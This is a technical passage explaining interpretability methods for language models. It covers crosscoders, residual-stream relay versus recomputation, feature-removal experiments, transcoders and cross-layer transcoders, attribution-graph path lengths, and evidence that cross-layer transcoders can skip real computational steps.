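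The individual latents seem to suggest the opposite. In the masked fmxcoder for Gemma 2 2B, a latent for US states and cities had a functional coherence of 6.9, and one for words with negative emotion had 7.0. A latent for digits and another for closing brackets both had 1.0. These examples come from the two extremes, so they don't show how closely coherence tracks meaning across the whole dictionary.

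Demou and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to classify each latent as detecting a concept or a surface pattern. It labeled 1,195 to 3,319 latents as concepts in the masked fmxcoders, compared with 128 to 405 in the standard crosscoders. This comparison changes both the weights and the masking, so it can't show that greater coherence produced the extra concepts. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4o-mini doesn't always make this distinction reliably and that each main result comes from one training run.

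### Why one layer may be enough

A latent that reads two layers can still represent a feature present at all eight. If two layers carried identical vectors, the latent could read only the lower one, only the upper one, or half from each. Its activation would be the same in all three cases, but its functional coherence would be 1, 1 and 2 respectively. The difference in score would then come from how the dictionary was trained, not from the network.

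Real layers aren't identical, but they are similar enough for this to matter. Lawson and colleagues found that neighbouring streams had high cosine similarities, which increased with model size. Reading more layers helps a detector only if the layers have different interference from other features. If each of eight layers gives a reading of the same feature with noise of standard deviation s, and the noise in every pair of layers has correlation r, their average has a standard deviation of

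s√((1 + 7r)/8)

If eight layers each carry a feature with noise of standard deviation s, averaging them reduces the noise to 0.35s when it is independent across layers. If the noise in each pair of layers has a correlation of 0.9, averaging reduces it only to 0.96s, so the other seven layers add almost nothing to the first. High correlations are likely because the skip connection carries interference forward along with the feature.

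Similar concepts also appear at layers that are further apart. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on four layers of each Gemma 3 model, from 25% to 85% of the way through the network. Each latent reads one layer and reconstructs that layer and later ones. They initialized the dictionary with latents from single-layer SAEs. Simply combining these produced redundant latents for "more or less the same concept", so they left out latents from later layers whose reading direction best matched the output direction of an earlier one. After training, the decoder vectors were still fairly similar to those from the single-layer SAEs.

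Lindsey and colleagues found that when each latent could read only one layer, performance for a given dictionary size lagged behind that of the full crosscoder by a factor of three to four. Part of this gap may arise because these latents also can't help reconstruct layers below the one they read, so the result doesn't show how much is gained from reading several layers.

### How much of the spread comes from masking?

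Masking favours latents that read several layers, even if each layer contains the same information. Suppose two layers are identical, each is masked independently with probability 0.05, and a latent's activation should be 1. If the latent reads only one layer, its average squared error is 0.05. If it gets half its activation from each, masking one layer leaves an activation of 0.5, and the average squared error is 0.026. Training therefore favours the latent that reads both, although the underlying network is the same.

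In experiments on Pythia-410M, masking each layer 10% of the time raised functional coherence from about 2 to about 4. Without masking, reducing the dictionary's weights to an eighth left coherence between 1.5 and 2.1. The language model was the same throughout, so a latent's coherence can't be taken as the number of layers its feature naturally spans.

Even with masking, a latent can use a layer only if that layer contains information related to the concept, so the high score for US states and cities is some evidence that this information is available in most of the eight layers. A low score is much weaker evidence that the information is missing. The digit detector scored only 1.0 even with masking, although whether a token is a digit is obvious from the token itself and probably remains readable in many layers.

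The cutoff for keeping a latent active can also inflate the score. Suppose three layers contribute 5, 0.5 and 0.5 to an activation of 6, and any activation below 5.6 is set to zero. Removing any one layer switches the latent off, so all three relative changes are 1 and the functional coherence is 3. Without the cutoff, it would be 1.2. Training without masking also doesn't expose a crosscoder to zeroed inputs, so comparing crosscoders trained with and without masking partly measures how well each handles missing data.

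### Which layers compute the concept?

Zeroing a vector in the crosscoder's input doesn't change the language model's computation, which has already finished. Suppose layer 3 writes a Copenhagen feature and the next eight layers only pass it on. None of those eight layers computes the feature, but if the crosscoder covers them and the latent's decoder norms are equal across them, its norm coherence is 8. Its functional coherence could be anything from 1 to 8, depending on which copies the latent reads.

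If the feature is absent at first and each of the eight layers adds an equal part of it, the decoder norms without rescaling are proportional to 1, 2, 3, ..., 8, and the norm coherence is 36/8 = 4.5. Functional coherence could still be close to 1, because the last layer's stream contains everything the earlier layers wrote. The average norm coherence above 7 in Pythia-410M looks more like relay than steady growth, but this is weak evidence because the initial weights were even.

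To explain how a layer produces a concept, researchers also need to know how the layer's inputs combine. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) examines this in TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, using a crosscoder for 17 points before and after the model's sublayers. The researchers tried to derive a mathematical guarantee of the model's performance from the crosscoder alone, but for the whole model, the error terms were too large for the guarantee to be useful.

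Some of the error arose because several latents affected the same MLP neuron. On average, the strongest latent accounted for 30% of the total magnitude of the latents' contributions to a neuron. In the middle layer, keeping only the strongest latent at each neuron preserved about 10% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered. Training the crosscoder to concentrate each neuron's input in one latent raised this to 63%. Therefore, even when a crosscoder correctly identifies which concepts are present, most of the computation can depend on how they combine, which neither decoder norms nor coherence scores measure.

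## Is a repeated feature passed along, strengthened or computed again?

A crosscoder can show that a feature for Copenhagen is present in twenty layers, but not whether those layers pass along one early write, strengthen it or compute the feature again from other information. Passing it along is the simplest explanation. The main reason to doubt that this is enough is that the residual stream's norm grows with depth.

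### Why relay may not be enough

*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that the stream's length grows by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma 2 2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers the paper analyses. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes much larger growth, often several orders of magnitude between the embeddings and the final layers. Part of the difference may come from where the measurement starts, since an embedding can be much shorter than the stream a few layers later.

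If later layers leave a component unchanged, it makes up a smaller share of what each sublayer reads as the stream grows. Suppose an early layer writes a Copenhagen component of length 3 into a stream that then has length 5, so the component's share is 0.6. If the stream grows to length 30, the unchanged component's share falls to 0.1. To keep the share at 0.6, the component would have to grow to length 18, so later layers would have to add 15 in the same direction, five times the original write.

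This strengthening could be spread over many layers or concentrated in a few. In GPT-2 small, the stream lengthens by about 11% per layer, so a component could keep its share if each layer added 11% to it, or if one layer in every six or seven doubled it. Gemma 2 2B needs much less strengthening, because a component that no layer amplifies still keeps two-thirds of its share.

But layers can't restore every feature this way. If they did, each write would be parallel to the stream, which would get longer without changing direction. Lombardo and colleagues found that writes were nearly perpendicular to the stream at every depth in Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2. Any amplification must therefore be selective, or small compared with the rest of what the layers write.

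Engineers call this loss of influence dilution. According to *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026), it forces deep layers to produce disproportionately large writes to keep their effect on the stream. *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the plain sum with a combination of earlier writes, weighted according to the input. A layer that uses the city can then give a high weight to the write that contains it, however far back that write is. In a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion active per token, this change made the sizes of the writes more uniform across depth and improved performance on every task tested. Dilution therefore seems to hurt performance in ordinary transformers, but the result doesn't show that they respond by amplifying features.

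A diluted feature can also remain readable. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length 30 typically has a component of 30/√4096 ≈ 0.47 along any given direction. The Copenhagen component of 3 is more than six times as large, and a later layer could use larger input weights to make up for its smaller share. Real features interfere with one another more than random vectors do, so the margin in a trained model is probably narrower. To find out whether a network relies on relay, we therefore have to examine what its layers write.

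### Splitting a reading into writes

Because the stream is a running sum, the reading along a feature's direction c on entering layer l is

c·h(l) = c·h(0) + [c·a(0) + c·m(0)] + … + [c·a(l−1) + c·m(l−1)]

If the network only passes the feature along, one early term is large and the later ones are close to zero. Strengthening the feature or computing it again adds more positive terms.

Some terms can be negative. A reading of 8 might consist of 3 from the first write, −1 from the next layer, and 4 and 2 from later layers. Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's writes. To see which parts of a write the next layer cancels, they used that layer's Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in each output entry per unit change in each input entry. Where this cancellation occurs, they found one subspace in which the next layer removes the previous write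 almost one for one. In a smaller subspace, it reinforces the write, so the same pair of layers can erase one feature and amplify another.

Some terms may have nothing to do with the feature. If a late layer writes a vector of length 20 about another subject, with a cosine of 0.1 to c, it adds 2 to the Copenhagen reading. These accidental contributions grow as writes get longer. To detect them, an experimenter can test whether the contribution appears only in texts about Copenhagen.

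### Removing the first write

To tell amplification from recomputation, the experimenter subtracts the first write's component along c, reruns the rest of the network, and measures the later writes. The table shows a made-up example in which layer 4 writes the city first.

| Layer | Write along c, normal run | Write along c, first write removed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0 | The first write |
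| 5 | −1 | 0 | Partial correction of the first write |
| 9 | 4 | 0 | Amplification |
| 14 | 2 | 2 | Recomputation, or a computation in parallel with the first |
| 20 | 0 | 1.5 | Self-repair |
| Total reading | 8 | 3.5 | |

The write at layer 9 disappears because it depended on the earlier copy. Layer 14 writes the same amount in both runs, so it must use other information, such as the original token. Layer 20 writes the city only when the first copy is missing. An experimenter who saw only the final reading fall from 8 to 3.5 couldn't tell how much of the remaining 3.5 came from layer 14, which normally writes the feature, and how much came from layer 20, which acts as a backup.

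A later write can disappear even if the later layer didn't read the first write directly. Layer 9, for example, might have read a copy that layer 7 made. The local test by Csordás and colleagues can distinguish direct from indirect reading because it leaves the layers in between unchanged.

Removing a feature can also change later writes that don't use it, because normalisation rescales what remains. If the experimenter removes a component of length 3 from a stream of length 5, the remainder has length 4. Normalisation then divides by 4 instead of 5, so every other feature reaches the next sublayer 25% stronger. A control that removes an unrelated component of the same length can show how much of the change comes from this rescaling.

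Drift is a more serious problem, because the experimenter may remove the wrong direction. A common method projects c out of the stream with h ← h − (c·h)c. If the network has rotated a feature of length 2 to a direction whose cosine with c is 0.6, the projection leaves a remainder of length 1.6. Later layers can still read this remainder, and the experimenter may mistake what they write for recomputation.

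*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) found much larger rotations than this. For 17 concepts in 29 language models, it subtracted the average stream for texts that don't express a concept from the average for matched texts that do. It then followed the direction of this difference through a region of layers around a peak in how well it separates the two groups. The directions at the start and end of that region had an average absolute cosine of 0.285, compared with an estimated 0.970 if measurement noise were the only source of change. At a cosine of 0.285, projecting out the starting direction leaves 96% of the feature's length.

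When Henry removed the direction measured at the end of a region, the separation between the two groups fell by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. No single site accounted for the whole effect. The remaining third could come from other copies, from directions the projection missed, or from later writes. The rotation may include new features as well as drift, as when a layer adds "capital city" to Copenhagen in the earlier example. Henry's preprint also withdrew several claims from its first version, including the conclusion of one control, so other researchers should repeat the measurements before relying on the exact figures.

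### Experiments that remove a feature

Laptev and colleagues ran the removal test on individual SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B. For latents active after layers 6, 12 and 18, they took the closest matches in the residual stream before the layer and in the layer's attention and MLP outputs. They then subtracted a matching latent's contribution at a single token and checked whether the original latent was still active at the end of the layer.

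If the layer only relays or amplifies the feature, removing the copy in the earlier stream should be enough to switch it off. In most cases, switching it off required removing all the active matches, which suggests that many MLP and attention writes don't depend entirely on the matched copy in the stream. But removing only that copy often switched off the matching latent in the MLP or attention write as well, as amplification would predict. In many cases, the target latent stayed active even though none of its matches did.

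That last result could mean recomputation, but it could also come from how the SAE dictionaries represent features. If an SAE splits the city between two latents, subtracting one leaves the other in place. The SAEs also have activation thresholds, so a small drop in a latent's input can look like complete removal. For example, if a latent's threshold is 3 and its input falls from 4 to 2.5, its activation drops to zero although more than half of the input remains. The results are also somewhat noisy. Removing an MLP latent sometimes appeared to switch on a latent in the same layer's attention write, although attention runs before the MLP. The researchers attributed this to sporadic behaviour.

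In their steering experiment, which covered more layers, they suppressed latents related to scientific concepts while the model continued a sentence about the biggest problem in theoretical physics. Suppressing the latents at one layer and all earlier ones worked better than at one layer alone. This could be because later layers were writing the theme again, or because one layer's latents captured only part of it.

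*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) studies a direction, fitted at layer 40 of an 80-layer language model, that is linked to a behaviour the researchers call derailing. They removed the direction at every layer because Arditi and colleagues (2024) had warned that later layers can rewrite a component after its removal at one layer. This reduced derailing from 21 to 9 of 50 responses in one half of the experiment and from 23 to 5 in the other, while removing random directions had almost no effect. The experiment doesn't show how much rewriting occurs, because it doesn't compare these results with removal at a single layer. Removing the layer-40 direction may also have missed the feature at layers where the feature points in a different direction.

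*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports clearer evidence of recovery in Ouro, a looped model discussed earlier. The researchers removed the direction for a concept in the prompt that the answer depended on. In the full version of the experiment, Ouro kept 71% of its answers. When they removed the direction only in the second loop, it kept all 42, and they conclude that later loops derived the concept again. Removing the ten directions that together best reconstructed the state in the second loop left only 6 of the 42 answers. The network could apparently recover one concept from the rest of the stream, but not when much of the rest was removed too. In a looped model, however, the layers that first computed the concept run again. A standard transformer has no second pass, so a later layer would need its own weights to do the same computation.

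In an ordinary stack of layers, linearly readable information can return almost immediately after it is erased. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), researchers erased a measure of an object's spatial extent so that no linear probe could read it from the averaged tokens. One attention sublayer later, a new probe explained 90.9% of the variance in that measure, compared with 91.2% in the unaltered model. The researchers say this doesn't establish whether the model recomputed the erased representation or formed a different one.

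Erasing what a linear probe can read doesn't erase all the information about a property. Suppose two entries of the stream, s and t, are each 1 or −1 at random, and the property is their product. No linear probe on s and t can predict the product, because it is equally likely to be 1 or −1 whatever the value of s, and likewise for t. But a nonlinear sublayer can combine the two entries and write the product along a new direction, where a linear probe can read it perfectly. The astronomy result therefore shows that the remaining information was enough to rebuild a linear representation, but not that the unaltered model computes the property twice.

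### How neighbouring layers can share a computation

A later write can survive the removal test without being a second copy, because of the cross-layer superposition that Lindsey and colleagues describe. Ordinary superposition spreads a feature over many neurons in one layer, and in cross-layer superposition some of those neurons are in the next layer. Leaving attention aside, if an MLP f₁ doesn't change anything that the next MLP f₂ reads, then f₂(h + f₁(h)) = f₂(h), and the two work exactly in parallel, like one MLP with both sets of neurons.

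For example, suppose the network should write "Denmark" in proportion to the strength x of the Copenhagen feature, but never above 1. A single ReLU neuron can't do this, because its output keeps rising once it is active. Two can, with

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

The first neuron could be in layer 8 and the second in layer 9, both reading the city. For x = 2, layer 8 writes 2 along the Denmark direction and layer 9 writes −1, so the total reaches the correct value of 1 only after both layers have written.

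Layer 9 reads Copenhagen rather than Denmark, so removing layer 8's write doesn't change layer 9's write, even though layer 9 appears to correct layer 8 in the sum of writes. Layer 9 hasn't recomputed Denmark either, since the Denmark reading is −1 after the removal. An experimenter therefore has to check both whether the other writes survive and whether they still produce the feature. If they produce it in full, a later layer has recomputed it or made a parallel copy, but if they produce only part of it, the layers probably share one computation.

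The corrections that Patrawala and colleagues measured aren't purely parallel in this sense, because they grow roughly in proportion to the preceding layer's write. If the two layers worked independently, changing the first layer's write wouldn't change the correction. The parallel account fits the late layers of Llama 3.1 70B better than the early ones, because later layers depend much more on the early layers' writes.

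### What a single MLP does to existing features

Lindsey and colleagues looked more closely at a single MLP by training a crosscoder on two vectors, the stream before the MLP and the MLP's write. Each latent reads only the stream but helps reconstruct both vectors. Its relative decoder norm for the write is

‖d(write)‖ / (‖d(stream)‖ + ‖d(write)‖)

where d(stream) and d(write) are its decoder vectors for the two. The value is 0 if the latent contributes only to the stream, 1 if it contributes only to the write, and 0.5 if its two decoder vectors are equally long.

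The latents fell into three groups. Some were present only in the stream, as expected for features that the MLP leaves to the skip connection. Others appeared only in the write, and the researchers call these newly computed. One of them responds to words for uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional". To find its inputs, the researchers took the dot product of its reading direction with the output direction of each latent in the earlier stream, then multiplied the result by that latent's activation. The strongest inputs each responded to one such word in particular contexts. The researchers say they often saw an MLP combine specific cases into a more abstract feature in this way, but their evidence is anecdotal.

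The third group was present in both vectors. If the MLP only amplified these features, a latent's two decoder vectors should point the same way. For latents with a relative norm between 0.3 and 0.7, the directions agreed only slightly on average, and the agreement varied widely. The researchers suggest that MLPs pass on many features without nonlinear changes but write them in a different direction, which may explain why feature directions drift across layers.

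The original copy stays in the residual stream when an MLP writes another one. If the stream represents Copenhagen as (2, 0) and the MLP adds a copy as (0, 2), the stream then contains (2, 2). A later layer can read 2 along either axis, or 2.83 along the diagonal between them.

As with the crosscoder for all layers, a single latent can also combine the city in the residual stream with the country in what the layer writes, so some latents in the third group may hide a real computational step from city to country.

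### Does a new direction mean a new feature?

Researchers have also proposed using direction to distinguish a new step of computation from cross-layer superposition. If an upper layer reads what a lower layer wrote and writes in a nearly perpendicular direction, they would interpret the lower write as an intermediate result and the upper one as a new step. In cross-layer superposition, the layers should instead contribute to the same direction. In the four-entry example, writing Copenhagen as (2, 0, 0, 0) and then Denmark as (0, 2, 0, 0) meets the criterion for a new step.

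But so does writing Copenhagen as (2, 0, 0, 0) and then copying it to the unused entry as (0, 0, 0, 2). The two writes are perpendicular and the second depends on the first, yet both mean Copenhagen. Such cases may be common. In 15.4% of Henry's combinations of concept and model, the directions at the start and end of a region had a cosine below 0.1. The diagnostic can also miss steps. If the Denmark direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the Copenhagen direction, writing Denmark also raises the Copenhagen reading, so a real step looks partly like amplification.

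A better test uses texts that involve one concept without the other. Aarhus is also a Danish city, so if the upper direction is active for both Aarhus and Copenhagen, it probably represents Denmark or something else the cities share. If it is active for Copenhagen in many contexts but not for Aarhus, the network has probably copied its representation of Copenhagen to a new direction. Removing the lower write then shows whether the upper write depends on it, and removing the upper write shows whether the model's answer depends on the upper write.

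## How many steps does attribution find between a city and its country?

Removing one write shows whether a particular later write depends on it, while an attribution graph covers a whole prompt at once. The graph links every active latent to the later latents and outputs it influences, so an experimenter can follow "Denmark" back to "Copenhagen" and count the latents on the way. The count depends on the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues traced one prompt, an analogy about capital cities, through an 18-layer language model and reported an average path of 3.7 edges between prompt and output with one kind of dictionary and 2.3 with another.

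### Replacing MLPs with transcoders

SAEs are a poor basis for such a graph because they describe the stream but not the computation between layers. An MLP with thousands of neurons lies between a latent in one layer and a latent in the next, and the influence of one latent on the other varies with everything else those neurons receive. A transcoder takes the MLP's place. It reads the MLP's input x(l) and predicts the MLP's write m(l) from a few active latents:

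fᵢ = JumpReLU(eᵢ·x(l))

m(l) ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. As before, eᵢ is the direction that latent i reads and dᵢ is the vector it contributes.

Each per-layer transcoder reconstructs only what its own MLP adds to the residual stream, so it needs no latent for a feature that the MLP ignores. A chain of SAE latents for Copenhagen could appear only because the stream carries the feature forward, but a chain of transcoder latents suggests that several MLPs add something to the stream when the city is present.

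A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also reads the stream at one layer, but each latent has a separate output vector for that layer and for every later one. If dᵢ(k→l) is the vector that latent i of layer k contributes at layer l, the predicted write is

m̂(l) = Σₖ Σᵢ fᵢ(k) dᵢ(k→l), for all layers k up to l

If seven MLPs in a row write Copenhagen, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can describe all seven writes with one latent in the lowest of those layers. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) points out that per-layer transcoders are the special case of a CLT in which every output vector for a later layer is zero.

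Ameisen and colleagues train CLTs to minimise

loss = Σₗ ‖m(l) − m̂(l)‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c·‖dᵢ‖·fᵢ)

where ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of all of a latent's output vectors joined end to end, and λ and c are constants. The tanh function rises steeply at first and levels off at 1, so for strongly active latents the penalty comes close to counting how many are active.

Their largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token. When it replaced every MLP, the most likely next token stayed the same for 50% of test prompts. The researchers used only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement's predictions differ too often to explain the original model reliably, so the graphs use a corrected version.

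### How a graph assigns influence

For one prompt, the researchers add back whatever each reconstruction missed, as a constant called an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how strongly each token attends to each earlier one, and the numbers that normalisation divides by. The corrected model then has exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt. The input to every latent is also a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes, which can be token embeddings, error nodes or active latents. The contribution of source s to target t is the edge weight:

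edge(s→t) = fₛ × w(s→t)

Here fₛ is the source's activation, and w(s→t) is the change in the target's input per unit of that activation.

If the influence passes only through skip connections, w is the dot product of the target's reading direction with the sum of the source's output vectors for the layers before the target's (apart from the frozen normalisation factor). Suppose a Copenhagen latent in layer 3 of a CLT has activation 2, and its output vectors for layers 3, 4 and 5 have dot products of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 with the reading direction of a latent in layer 6. Then w is 0.8 and the edge weight is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. With per-layer transcoders, the layer-3 latent has only the output vector for layer 3, so its edge weight is 1. The remaining 0.6 comes from separate latents in layers 4 and 5, which may depend on the one in layer 3.

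Influence can also pass through attention, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains for a latent's direct effect on a possible next token. On the Copenhagen prompt, attention has to move information from the city's token to the final colon. This move doesn't lengthen the path, because frozen attention counts as part of an edge in the graph. The graph also can't show why attention selected the Copenhagen token.

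### From edges to an average path length

To measure the influence of whole paths, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge weight and divide the edges entering each node by their sum, so that they add up to 1. Let N be the matrix of these shares. Each entry of N gives the influence of one node on another along a single edge, each entry of N² gives the total along all paths of two edges, and so on. If pₖ is the total influence of the prompt's tokens on the output along paths of k edges, the average path length is

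(1p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + …) / (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …)

Suppose a graph contains the token "Copenhagen", two city latents in successive layers and the output "Denmark". The lower latent gets all its input from the token, and the upper one gets all its input from the lower one. The output gets 80% of its input from the upper latent and 20% directly from the lower one. The path through both latents has 3 edges and a strength of 0.8, while the path through the lower latent alone has 2 edges and a strength of 0.2. The average path length, weighted by strength, is 3 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 2.8. If a CLT merges the two city latents, only the path from token to city to output remains, and the average falls to 2, although the network hasn't changed.

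The average would also be 2.8 if the upper latent represented Denmark instead of Copenhagen, because path length is the number of edges, whether an edge is a real step or only connects two copies of the same feature.

Ameisen and colleagues report that CLTs generally give shorter paths and more complete graphs than per-layer transcoders. They give figures for example graphs, made with dictionaries of 10 million latents each:

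| Measure | Prompt | Per-layer transcoders | CLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | Analogy about capital cities | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Replacement score | Sentence ending in "telephone" | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Completeness score | Sentence ending in "telephone" | 0.78 | 0.80 |

A path of 2.3 edges has an average of only 1.3 latents between the token and the output.

The other two measures show how much of the graph consists of errors. Error nodes have no inputs, so a path traced back from the output ends when it reaches one. The replacement score is the share of the output's influence that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens. The completeness score measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from nodes other than error nodes, so it gives partial credit.

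The completeness scores are almost equal, so the large difference in replacement scores may mostly be another effect of path length. If 80% of each node's input comes from tokens and latents, the probability of avoiding every error node is 0.8² = 0.64 for a path of 2 edges and 0.8⁴ = 0.41 for a path of 4 edges. The CLT may therefore leave out almost as much per edge as the per-layer transcoders do, but have a higher replacement score because its paths are shorter.

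Errors also bias the average path length downwards, since long paths are more likely to reach an error node and drop out. Suppose half of the influence travels along paths of 2 edges and half along paths of 6, and 80% survives at each edge. The true average is 4, but the average over the surviving influence is about 3.2. Errors probably remove more of the long paths in the per-layer graphs, where more of the influence leads back to errors (63% on the "telephone" prompt).

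### The Copenhagen chain

On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The CLT collapses them into latents in layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues describe such paths as amplification, in which similar latents activate one another in sequence. They link amplification to the growth of the residual stream with depth, which they also found in their 18-layer model, and cite a conjecture by Heimersheim and Turner that this growth makes room for new information by drowning out the old.

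Transcoder latents represent what a layer writes to the residual stream, so the chain is better evidence against pure relay than a row of matching SAE latents would be. It's less clear that every latent in the chain writes Copenhagen. Labels usually come from the texts that activate a latent, so a latent that is active on "Copenhagen" but writes "capital city" or "Danish" could get the same label as one that strengthens the city's representation. A path of such latents would be a series of small steps rather than amplification. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would have to compare the latents' output vectors as well as the texts that activate them.

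Merging the chain helps when a per-layer dictionary lacks a good latent for one link, which would otherwise break the trace back to the token. But merging also changes which computations depend on which. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, and latents for the city and the country then keep reinforcing each other. The CLT graph does not show this mutual reinforcement.

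Suppose layer 5 reads Copenhagen and writes 1 unit of Denmark, and layer 6 reads Denmark and writes 0.5 units of Copenhagen. A single Copenhagen latent in layer 1 of a CLT can reproduce both writes, because it has output vectors for layers 5 and 6. If an experimenter then erases Denmark between the two layers, layer 6 of the network no longer writes Copenhagen, but the CLT still predicts 0.5 units.

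Ameisen and colleagues do not settle how far the network itself works this way. If it does, the computation is partly stepwise and partly gradual, because the city feature activates the country feature, which then strengthens the city feature, and both grow together over several layers.

### Can a CLT skip a real step?

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that CLTs can also merge features that aren't copies. Its main example is a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand, so they know every step. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first of its two MLP layers computes

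u₁ = ReLU(a − b − 1), u₂ = ReLU(b − a − 1)

u₃ = ReLU(c − d − 1), u₄ = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second computes

v = ReLU(u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄ − 1)

For a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, both u₁ and u₃ equal 1, so v is 1 and the answer is true. If c and d are equal instead, only u₁ is 1, so v is 0.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It rebuilt both layers' writes perfectly using eight latents in the first layer and none in the second. Four of the latents each detected one of the four input combinations that make the answer true, and the other four detected when one of the XORs was false. Together they wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer, so every path in the CLT from an input to the answer had two edges.

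Per-layer transcoders can't take this shortcut, because their first-layer latents have no output in the second layer. Their second-layer latent read only u₁ to u₄, as the real neuron does, which gives a path of three edges. The extra edge corresponds to a real dependency. Setting u₁ to u₄ to zero before the second layer makes the network write v = 0, but the CLT's first-layer latents still write the original answer.

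The sparsity penalty is lower for the shortcut. Suppose a latent has activation 1 and one output vector of length 1, and c = 1. Its penalty, in units of λ, is tanh(1) = 0.76. A second output vector of the same length, in another layer, makes the joined length √2, which raises the penalty by 0.13 to tanh(1.41) = 0.89. Using a separate latent for the second layer would raise it by 0.76 to 1.52. In CLTs that instead keep a fixed number of latents active, extra output vectors add no penalty.

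Readers of an early write-up questioned how much the example shows. One pointed out that a single MLP layer can compute the same function, and asked whether it matters that the CLT does so. The researchers replied that the network they built has two steps, and that a CLT is supposed to both reproduce the network's answer and explain how the network reaches it.

Another reader asked for inputs on which the CLT's output would be wrong, since wrong predictions are the practical harm of an unfaithful explanation. Such an input is easy to construct for a simple lookup table. Let four latents detect the four true combinations, the first with activation ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) and the others with the signs of a and b, of c and d, or both, reversed. Each writes its activation to v. This table is correct on all 16 inputs. But for the new input a = 1.5, b = −1, c = d = 1, the network gives u₁ = 1.5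 and v = 0.5, while all four latents stay at zero. The researchers agreed that such tests are useful but said that passing them wouldn't prove faithfulness, because two procedures for multiplying numbers can agree on every input and still take different steps.

Lookup tables also need many more latents as problems grow. To check whether m pairs of inputs all differ, a table needs a latent for each of the 2ᵐ true combinations, which is 4 for two pairs but 1,024 for ten. The two-step method needs 2m + 1 neurons, or 21 for ten pairs. The researchers acknowledge that such shortcuts may be infeasible for larger problems. But a language model's dictionary has millions of latents, and the penalty applies only to active ones, so a shortcut could still be worthwhile for a phrase that occurs often in the training text.

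The researchers proposed adding up the lengths of a latent's output vectors, as the crosscoder described earlier does, instead of joining the vectors. One reader who tried this on CLTs for Qwen 3 reported that it made little difference to how the active latents were spread over the layers and made the penalty harder to tune. The spread may have changed little because the tanh function cancels most of the change in the penalty. In the example above, adding the lengths gives a penalty of tanh(2) = 0.96, still far below the 1.52 for two latents. Applying tanh to each output vector separately would remove the discount. The researchers also suggested letting each latent write only to the next few layers, for example five, but hadn't tested this.

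### Signs of skipping in language models

Nobody knows the true steps in a real language model, so the evidence is indirect. The researchers trained a CLT and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 latents per layer and about 12–15 active in each. In the CLT, the lowest layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. With per-layer transcoders, the number of active latents was similar across layers, even when they trained all the layers jointly.

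They also built attribution graphs for several dozen prompts on Gemma 2 2B. With per-layer transcoders, the cumulative contribution to the most likely output grew roughly in proportion to depth. With a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), almost all of it came from latents in layers 0 and 1.

We would expect this whether CLTs skip steps or work as intended. A CLT that merges only true copies places each repeated feature in the layer where it first appears, so its lower layers will have more active latents and receive more of the attribution. The Gemma dictionaries also came from different training projects, so differences in training could explain part of the contrast.

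A closer comparison uses the MIT License, a software licence that appears in many files. Gemma 2 2B correctly predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the per-layer graph, two groups of late latents together raise the probability of "sell" to almost 100%. One group promotes forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "sale", and the other promotes present-tense verbs in lists. The CLT graph also has latents for "sell", but their inputs come mainly from latents in layers 0 and 1 that detect particular tokens or are active almost everywhere. The researchers found no counterpart to the group for present-tense verbs.

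According to the per-layer graph, the model uses general grammar and adds a correction for the memorised text, but according to the CLT graph, it looks up the whole phrase.

To test whether the verb latents were general, the researchers had a language model generate 20 other prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs. The latents were active in 11 of them and in none of 20 control prompts. Steering the latents negatively changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect in an invented licence that the model couldn't have memorised. The model therefore responds to this direction in ordinary text as well as in the memorised licence.

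One reader replied that this might be a single missing latent rather than a systematic fault. The researchers say that the CLT could be right and the per-layer graph could contain an intermediate step that the model doesn't use. The steering results make this less likely for the verb latents, but they don't show what activates those latents in the licence. Either a general rule about lists or a lookup of the memorised phrase could activate them.

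CLTs can also divide a computation differently from a mechanism that researchers already partly understand. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies a CLT to GPT-2 small on the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should continue with a number above 11. Hanna and colleagues had found MLP neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones across many starting years. In the CLT, one relevant latent promoted large numbers whatever the starting year, and another was active only for starting years from 6 to 14 and promoted completions from about 10 to 30. Several narrow latents apparently covered what individual neurons did more generally.

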